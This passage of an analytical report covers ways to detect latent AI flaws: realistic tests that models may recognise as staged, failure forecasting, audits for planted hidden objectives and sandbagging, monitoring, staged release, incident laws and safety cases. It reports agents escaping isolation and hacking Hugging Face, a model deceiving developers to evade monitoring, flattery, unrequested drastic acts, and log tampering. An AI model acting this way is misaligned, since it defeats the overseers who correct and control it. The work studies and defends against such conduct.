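The improvement is clear for all four models, but even Sonnet 4.6 still judged the test less realistic in about three out of four pairs. In a smaller set of coding scenarios, using real coding software raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Using both methods together raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%.

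Tests may look artificial because their stories are dramatic, with secret orders and chances to escape. To check this, Ahlqvist and colleagues began tests with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each test with the session it came from. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best method won less than 20% of these comparisons. So an ordinary task isn't enough to make a test look real, because the simulated surroundings also reveal that it's a test.

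More realistic tests also revealed different faults. Ordinary tests had hidden some of Sonnet 4.6's faults, since the harmful request was usually obvious and the model refused. In the realistic tests it went along with harm that was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Ordinary tests had exaggerated some of GPT-5.5's faults, and it produced less worrying behaviour in the realistic ones. Much of its bad score in ordinary tests came from drastic acts that nobody had asked for, such as e-mailing a regulator, and the realistic tests did not create the conditions that provoked them.

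Realism costs money that could pay for more testing. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar sum on longer ordinary tests, giving the auditor 235 moves instead of 30, and the worst of the resulting conversations contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic tests did. They think more testing is the better way to find as many faults as possible, because current models rarely seem to game their tests. Realism matters more when a test finds nothing and someone has to interpret that result.

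As the auditor makes its moves more natural, the test drifts from what it was meant to examine. For GPT-5.5, the score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. AI judges produced the realism scores, and no human checked them. A copy of the tested model also helps to design the test, so a model with concealed aims might steer the design. The researchers saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

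### Replaying real conversations

Testers can use real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, kept the beginning of each, and had the new model write the next reply. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had added the method to its pre-release checks (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*). In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

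A replay of this kind would probably have contained GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in everyday conversations. Somebody would still have had to measure it.

One possible weakness of replaying a conversation is that the earlier replies come from a different model. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' own past replies and asked whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of insertions that contradicted its usual preferences, and never disowned its own text. It disowned 88% of inserted replies that described serious misconduct, but the study had no genuine misconduct by the same model for comparison. In an ordinary replay, the older model's replies probably stand out less.

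A larger limit is that past conversations contain only past triggers. They can't show how a new model will behave in a six-hour task if earlier models worked for only minutes, or how people will respond to its habits.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A company may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. If none of n tests finds a failure, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which is far too loose for that many requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same tests by measuring near misses.

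A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the request's elicitation probability, p. A tester who tries each request once will probably see only refusals, but can estimate p by repeating the request many times, or calculate the chance of one particular answer from the probabilities the model gives to each word in it.

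The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Collect a sample of requests, for example 1,000, of the kind that people will send after release.
2. Measure p for each one.
3. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a value is in the sample, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

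The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard patterns, and this line corresponds to one of them. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the most dangerous request in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is:

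| Number of requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who tried all 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Small risks also accumulate over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous.

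To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against the rest. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was about fiftyfold, so a minority of forecasts must have been off by far more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02.

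Underestimates are the dangerous mistakes, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different standing instructions, with an average error of 0.05. These forecasts covered only multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to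 those may differ from what it does in actual use.

All of this assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer, and the model is otherwise almost faultless. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of including that phrase. If the sample doesn't include it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and the line through them predicts only how the model handles ordinary requests. At a billion requests a day, the forecast would miss about 1,000 failures a day.

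The method therefore works only if the flaw grows gradually, as the strain on a bridge grows with the load. Most software flaws don't grow this way. For example, a program that crashes on blank fields and works perfectly on everything else has no near misses to measure. Elicitation probabilities partly solve this problem for a model that becomes slightly more likely to misbehave as a request gets closer to the worst case.

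Shared triggers are also a problem because the calculation treats requests as separate draws. If a news event leads millions of people to send a new kind of request on the same afternoon, last month's sample is a poor guide to that afternoon's requests. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of request, but they suggest updating the forecast continually after release, which would help with gradual changes.

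### Looking for a hidden objective

Inspection can find a flaw without the trigger ever occurring, even in a test. AI models are hard to inspect because their internal mechanisms are hard to interpret. Researchers have measured how well they can interpret them by hiding something in a model and seeing who finds it.

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published such an experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed mistakes in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed mistake was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the mistakes were fictional, so an outsider could not recognise the objective from the answers alone, and that attempts to extract it through conversation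 failed.

Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

This is good evidence that access helps, but it rests on one team's failure. The successful teams could also search the training data, which may have helped them as much as looking inside the model. Outside auditors often have neither kind of access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this game and another, in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

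Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or praising only one company's researchers, and had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, look for them. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could then name ten candidate behaviours, and succeeded if one was right.

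Ordinary conversation exposed the model's flaw in 35.5% of attempts, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity did less well overall, but they helped in some cases. For example, one model criticised AI regulation only when someone discussed a specific law. Conversation alone exposed this in 1 of 16 attempts, and a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics raised that to 8 of 16.

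Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group future models will resemble, so a tool that has worked only on the easy ones may give false confidence.

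The investigator also overlooked evidence it already had, sometimes asking general questions even after a tool had pointed to the right subject. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

### Testing for a behaviour without its trigger

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a way to test for a suspected behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They briefly train a copy of the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, letting the training change only 3% to 25% of the numbers it would normally adjust. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up faster than one that doesn't. Neither model learns it if the training can change too few numbers, and both learn it if the training can change all of them.

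One experiment used five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved, for example by ignoring obvious risks or leaving work unfinished, only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish it from the harmless model, but limited training did so in all five pairs.

An auditor rarely has an otherwise identical model without the flaw, so Kane and colleagues also compared how quickly a single model learned different behaviours. This identified the hidden behaviour in four of the five models. The method also worked on a flaw that arose naturally: an open Qwen model sometimes claims to have run computer code when it cannot run any. When training could change only 5% of the model's parameters, this behaviour reached 64% of the level it reached under full training. For two behaviours that an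 earlier large search had failed to find in that model, the figure was 0%.

The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, though a rough guess may be enough. For seven of the *AuditBench* models, examples on a related subject were sufficient. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A judge may also reasonably object that a model trained to misbehave will misbehave. The auditor can answer by showing that another model learned the same behaviour more slowly, or that the same model learned a different behaviour more slowly.

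In most of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour deliberately. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviour will also find behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural flaws are harder to find, because narrow training may leave clearer traces in a model than a flaw that develops gradually. The auditors in these games also know there is something to find, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a real model has to decide whether to keep looking.

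### Which flaws each route can show a judge

The routes differ in how easily a judge can check their evidence, as much as in what they can find.

| Route | What the critic needs | What the judge gets | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate the trigger | A good guess at the trigger | A record of the system failing | Triggers nobody thought of, or that the system recognises as staged |
| Forecast from near misses | A sample that resembles future use | An estimated probability | Flaws that appear without any near misses |
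| Inspect the mechanism | Access, and often a guess at the behaviour | Internal evidence that may need an expert | Mechanisms that nobody can yet read |

Simulation suits flaws whose trigger people can describe in general terms, such as an agent's tendency to work around a blocked website. A judge with no technical training can read the record and see what the agent did. With win rates below 30%, the developer will often be able to reply that the scene was artificial. That defence is weaker if the agent behaved badly in a realistic copy of its ordinary work.

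Forecasts suit failures that are rare because they depend on words that seldom come up, as when a model that usually refuses a request occasionally complies. The judge has to accept the calculation behind the forecast and an assumption about future users. But the judge can soon check a forecast for the next million requests, and a critic whose earlier forecasts came true can show that record to a sceptical judge.

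Routine tests and forecasts are not much use for finding a flaw that appears only under one exact condition. Someone has to read the design, as a competent reviewer could have done with Google's code. People can't yet read AI models that way, although limited training can sometimes reveal a behaviour even when the condition that triggers it is unknown.

Critics can also use one method to prepare for another. With the model that opposed AI regulation, the internal evidence only suggested a subject to ask about. The investigator then asked the model about it, and anyone could see the bias in its answers. So an internal signal that a judge can't interpret may lead to a test that the judge can follow. With Volkswagen the order was reversed. The road measurements came first and gave regulators a reason to demand an explanation of the software.

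The hardest case is the trigger that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which is an AI having enough power to win a conflict with people. Testers can't give an AI that power. They can only simulate it, and the AI may recognise the simulation. No sample of today's requests includes a case where the AI has that power, either. The remaining option is to inspect the model's internals, but in *AuditBench* the tools that read or changed a model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, even though the investigator knew there was a hidden behaviour to find.

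## What late evidence means for oversight

Tests, forecasts and inspection will miss some flaws, and people will learn of those only from a failure. The harm that builds up by then depends on how long each stage of discovery takes.

### The parts of the delay

The delay between releasing a flawed system and repairing it has three parts:

- From release to trigger, people use the system and nothing goes wrong. Only a test that supplies the trigger, or a look at the mechanism, can reveal the flaw.
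- From trigger to notice, the system is failing and nobody has realised it.
- From notice to correction, somebody knows, but still has to reach whoever can act, and the repair takes time.

| Case | Release to trigger | Trigger to notice | Notice to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2025 | 14 days | Minutes | Under an hour for the kill switch |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Almost none | 3 days | About a day to begin |
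| Madoff's fund | Many years | Almost none | Never complete, because the money was gone |

Faster engineers would barely have shortened Google's delay, because nearly all of it came before the trigger. With GPT-4o, the useful step would have been measuring flattery from the first day. The last part of a delay can be long even when nothing needs repair. OpenAI, for example, took four weeks to tell an Australian agency about a breach that its security team had already recorded.

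Some failures unfold in steps, which leaves time to intervene before they cause harm. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack with its newer monitoring on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolation, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures. Its engineers also knew about the attack when they improved the monitoring, so an unfamiliar attack might take longer to spot.

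### What grows in the meantime

A successful product gains users in the time before something triggers its flaw. Suppose the number of users doubles every three months, growing 16-fold in a year. Suppose also that the product had a 10% chance of being flawed at release, and that the trigger, which would affect every user at once, has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring on any day. A flawed product then has a 69% chance of going a year without a failure. By Bayes' rule, a year without a failure lowers the chance that the product is flawed from 10% to about 7%.

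The product is now a little less likely to be flawed, but a failure would reach 16 times as many people, so the expected number of people affected if the trigger came the next day has risen more than elevenfold. Most people would still feel safer with the product after a year than on the day it came out.

Dependence grows as well. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its operations can go back to doing it by hand in the first month. After two years the staff who knew how may have left. Each failure then costs more, and so does switching the system off, which gives the hospital a reason to hesitate when somebody reports a problem. (Fear of starting a run had a similar effect on the SEC staff who looked into Madoff.)

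### Ten failures a day, or none and then millions

Imagine an AI service that people use 100 million times a day. It has a scattered flaw, which makes it fail once in 10 million uses, at random. Testers who try it a million times before release should expect 0.1 failures, and the chance that they see none is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 90%

If a service fails on average once in 10 million uses, testers need about 30 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, by the rule of three. After release, at 100 million uses a day, users reach that number in about seven hours. The service then fails about ten times a day, so the evidence the testers lacked appears almost immediately.

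When a flaw shows only in use, someone still has to notice the failure. If a system fails ten times a day and users report only 1% of failures, the first report comes after about ten days and 100 failures. If the repair then takes five days, there will have been about 150 failures in all. A monitor that catches half of the failures would give its first alert after about five hours, and the total would fall to about 52. Almost all of those happen during the repair, so the developer should work next on repairing faster.

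The same service could instead have a flaw with a shared trigger. Each day there is a one in 1,000 chance that some condition occurs and makes every use fail until somebody stops the service. Testing for one afternoon has about a 0.1% chance of catching this flaw, whether the test runs a million trials or a billion.

A year without failures includes 36.5 billion uses of the service but only 365 trials of the trigger, one a day. The 95% upper bound on the trigger's daily chance is therefore about 0.8%, eight times the true figure. Counting every use as a separate trial would wrongly put the failure rate below about one in 12 billion. When the trigger arrives, the service fails about 69,000 times a minute. If engineers stop it in 40 minutes, as Google's did with their kill switch, it fails about 2.8 million times. The scattered flaw would take about 760 years to cause as many failures.

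### When learning from failures is enough

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when people can safely learn from an AI's mistakes. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. When conditions change, the AI may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

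His formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can cost, compared with the best alternative, if the AI behaves well afterwards.
- k is the latency, the number of further decisions the AI makes before its developer can retrain it on the latest data.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for the AI's total result to fall short of a well-behaved AI's by no more than a fixed multiple of

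ρ × k × √T

If T grows by a factor of 100, the permitted shortfall grows by a factor of only 10, so the shortfall per decision falls to a tenth of its earlier value. This is useful only if ρ × k, the total damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Suppose each failure of the imaginary service ruins a booking and costs $10. The scattered flaw does only $1,500 of damage before it is repaired. But ρ × k measures the most damage that all the decisions before a correction could do together, whichever flaw the service has. A five-day repair leaves time for 500 million decisions, so the worst case is $5 billion, and a shared trigger could cause it. An off switch that works in 40 minutes reduces the worst case to about $28 million. Switching the service off limits the damage in the same way as retraining, though users lose the service.

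If each failure could kill a patient instead, even the scattered flaw would be intolerable, because it could cause ten deaths a day. Even when a flaw appears often and early, then, learning from it may do too much harm. Christiano requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize control of resources from people, and the flaw that Yudkowsky and Soares fear violates that requirement in a single step.

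AI decisions can lead to harm even when the stakes of each one are low. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days, no single AI decision could do much harm, but the situation could still deteriorate through a thousand small steps that people didn't understand. Retraining helps only if somebody can tell a bad decision from a good one. For example, training GPT-4o on users' approval made it flatter them more.

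The formal argument has two further gaps. It starts by assuming that people can calculate exactly how good each decision was, but Christiano accepts that they can't, partly because some results take years to appear. Its guarantee also holds only for "convex" problems, in which repeated small improvements always lead towards the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but he expects something similar to hold there, on less formal grounds.

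### The case for learning from use

OpenAI once thought human-level AI would arrive in a single jump. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If a jump were coming, developers could only practise for it, and would have to treat today's models with more caution than their abilities call for. OpenAI took that approach with GPT-2, which it at first withheld. If progress is gradual, developers learn to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, so withholding a system would reduce safety as well as cost money.

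OpenAI's experience with the long-running model gives this view some support. It found that models which did better on tests built from that model's failures also behaved better in use. Most flaws in ordinary software are also fairly easy to find, since common faults show up early and a small group of users will meet many of them.

Even when progress is gradual, the first failure may come late. A weakness can grow a little each year and cause no visible failure until the final year, as in the worked example of the Ponzi scheme.

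The first failure may also be impossible to undo. OpenAI closed the long-running model's post on GitHub too late to stop others from using the method. Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which the firm Prime Intellect was testing on the same public benchmark, used the method in its own entry and credited the post. The method was harmless, but closing the post would have been no more effective if the method had been for making a weapon.

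A failure may also go unnoticed, and the record of a cautious release will then wrongly show no failure. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. It also expects that some models may be too risky for general release, and mentions limiting them to trusted users or releasing only the AI's outputs.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Fewer people are then exposed when a flaw is triggered, though staging doesn't make the trigger come sooner.

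Suppose the developer of the imaginary service starts with 1% of users for two weeks. They use it 14 million times, so the scattered flaw has a 75% chance of causing at least one failure. The chance that the developer hears of one is much lower:

| First stage, two weeks | Failures expected | Chance of hearing of one if users report 1% | Chance if a monitor catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users | 1.4 | 1.4% | 50% |
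| 10% of users | 14 | 13% | 99.9% |

Without monitoring, the developer would probably record no failures even in the larger stage, and would release a flawed service with more confidence than before.

The shared trigger has only a 1.4% chance of occurring in those two weeks. If it does, the small stage limits a day of failures to a million uses instead of 100 million. But the developer would have to wait about eight years for a 95% chance of seeing it. Some shared triggers can't occur in a small stage at all because they depend on the size of the system, as a run on a fund depends on there being many investors.

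Early users may also differ from later ones. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that behaviour in use depends on the model, the software around it and the setting. It gives a hypothetical example of two clinics with the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction, while the other has software that makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it answers. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference. By the same reasoning, a successful trial among a company's engineers is rather weak evidence about hospital patients, and each new kind of user calls for a new stage.

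An audit of 11 well-known benchmarks found that none scored whether a model's answers help users check them, for instance by citing sources or admitting doubt. Such help can affect how soon people notice a failure. A developer could do well on all 11 benchmarks with a model whose mistakes users can't detect.

### Monitoring, and what it costs

Monitoring shortens the time between a flaw being triggered and someone noticing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a layered monitoring system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (roughly every word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These review the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.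 OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising.

The monitoring system has since caught at least one real breach. In September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. One success under conditions the system was built for is little evidence of how well it would catch failures that look like normal work.

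OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a company monitors 10 million tasks a day, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy more than 200 people full time. Automated investigators can dismiss most of the false alerts, but every filter may also discard a true one.

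A monitor also needs accurate records, because an agent that can edit its own log can delay the discovery of a flaw indefinitely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

### The ability to withdraw

Once someone notices a failure, the quickest correction is usually to go back to an older version or switch the system off. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because it had kept that version. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up both options, because nobody can recall the copies.

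For a shared trigger, withdrawing the system quickly may be the only response that helps much, since neither a small first stage nor years of monitoring is likely to reveal the flaw in advance. Withdrawal works if each failure is small and the failures continue for a while, but it is useless if all the harm happens in the first minute or if the AI can prevent people from switching it off.

The rule for when to use an off switch matters as much as the switch. Under OpenAI's procedure, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They should therefore pause if they are still unsure, whereas OpenAI went ahead with the GPT-4o release despite doubts.

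### Duties to report incidents

An outside party can't respond to a failure that the developer keeps to itself. Three laws now address this:

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |

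California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the two laws share some key definitions but differ sharply on the reporting deadline.

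Most incidents these laws cover involve harm that has already happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The EU's definition of a serious incident is likewise based on outcomes such as a death or serious damage to property. Near misses, which can reveal a latent flaw with the least harm, mostly fall outside these laws.

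One important exception is that New York's list includes a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's matching clause applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue in good faith that a small deception does not show such a risk.

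New York's legislators had earlier tried a broader definition. The text that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced counted an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording covers near misses, though a developer would have had to decide what counted as demonstrable.

Reporting deadlines also can't shorten the time before discovery. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, the warning would have come about two weeks earlier, but the 54 days before discovery would have been the same. A deadline that starts at discovery may even discourage developers from looking for problems, because they have nothing to report if they find nothing. A duty to report therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor.

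It also matters whether the rules cover models that a company uses only internally, since several of the 2026 incidents involved such models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company plans to comply with the Californian and European laws, applies its risk assessments to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from evading oversight.

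Reports can also warn other developers about flaws their systems may share, even when the reports are slow. If one developer's agents get around website blocks, others can check whether theirs do too.

### Who should have to prove what

All of these measures still leave a period in which a critic suspects a flaw but can't show it. Somebody must decide whether people may use the system in the meantime. They can keep using it if critics have to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe first.

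Developers usually present their proof as a safety case, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to older safety-critical industries. The case has to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, though it need not show that the risk is zero. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

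When neither side can produce new evidence, the choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Keeping a sound system out of use loses 1 unit of benefit, and keeping a flawed one out loses nothing.

| Loss if a flawed system is released | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
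| 99 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

Releasing a system is the better choice when the probability of a flaw is below D / (D + L), where D is the loss from blocking a sound system and L is the loss from releasing a flawed one. If L is 3 times D, that threshold is 25%, and if L is 99 times D, it is 1%. It therefore seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on critics when a system's failures would be small and reversible, and on the developer when the system could do great and permanent harm.

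This doesn't settle the dispute about advanced AI, because people disagree about the probability. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should release even when the loss is 99. But when the loss is that large, estimates of 10% and 50% lead to the same decision, so people who hold those estimates don't have to agree on a number before they act.

Putting the burden on the developer also changes what a critic has to do. The SEC would not have needed to prove that Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme. It could have told him to produce confirmation of his shares from the Depository Trust Company, and stopped him when he didn't. Likewise, a critic of a safety case only has to show that one necessary step lacks support, which is much easier than finding the flaw. This also helps critics who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing. (Holding back the developer's profits until the trigger has had time to arrive is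 a weaker remedy, for the reason Foster and Young gave about delayed bonuses.)

### What a safety case can rest on

One objection to making developers prove that a system has no such flaw is that this would permanently ban the system. If nobody can show that the flaw exists before the system is used, the developer can't show that it doesn't.

That doesn't follow, because a safety case can argue that any flaw would do little damage instead of proving that there are no flaws. This is Christiano's condition in another form. A developer might claim that an agent can't reach the internet, that monitors will report an escape within 30 minutes, and that the agent could do nothing irreversible in that time. An outsider can test each of these claims without knowing the agent's goals. OpenAI reasons similarly in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, it relies heavily on isolation and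 monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on a model to behave well.

Claims about safeguards can also be wrong. The model that reached the internet in September did so after OpenAI had begun to tighten isolation. The monitoring worked, so the claim about monitoring held when the claim about isolation failed. Arguments that rely on several safeguards are strongest when the safeguards don't share a weakness.

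Arguments that a model is safe become harder to make once it leaves the laboratory. A useful agent needs access to real websites, files and accounts, so the argument has to rely more on how the agent behaves. Flaws that nobody can show before a failure matter most when the argument relies on behaviour.

Anthropic expects a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages, and a document that long can easily contain an error that nobody can locate. If a case rests on 50 claims, each independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 61%. For 99% confidence in the whole case, each claim would have to be about 99.98% likely to be true. A shorter case with a few claims that a judge can test is more useful than a thorough one that the judge can only skim.

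In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it reported that it had introduced them, along with a safety review before each new stage of development and use. Its own staff and board committees carry out or oversee these reviews, so OpenAI both makes the safety case and judges it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted more people to have a veto, and he wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would give reviewers evidence before any harm.

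### The price of waiting

Delay has serious drawbacks even when it is the right choice. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to research. Some of the paused work was safety research, which OpenAI had to move to the new environments first. A developer that waits may also fall behind one that doesn't, and if the less careful company then leads, the delay has done little for safety.

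A delay improves understanding of a model only if somebody uses the time to test it, improve its safeguards or examine its internals. A regulator who orders a delay should be able to name the question it is meant to answer. OpenAI's two-week pause meets this standard, since engineers used it to attack and strengthen their own research environments.

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a less definite remedy, an emergency court order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by third parties. He argued that OpenAI admits that it does not fully understand its product and that the product poses an existential risk. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry. The admissions are a fair reason to ask the company for a safety case, but such an order also needs to specify what the third parties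 would check. Otherwise, no evidence could ever be enough to lift it.

Less drastic rules can limit the harm from false alarms. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates a year, of which five are seriously flawed. Its testers feel uneasy about four of the flawed updates and 19 of the sound ones. If the company cancels every update they feel uneasy about, it loses 19 sound updates to stop four flawed ones. If it instead delays each of these updates by a week while somebody turns the unease into a specific test, the 19 sound updates are each a week late, and the testers have a chance to prove the flaws in the other four. They will still miss the fifth flawed update, because it made nobody uneasy.
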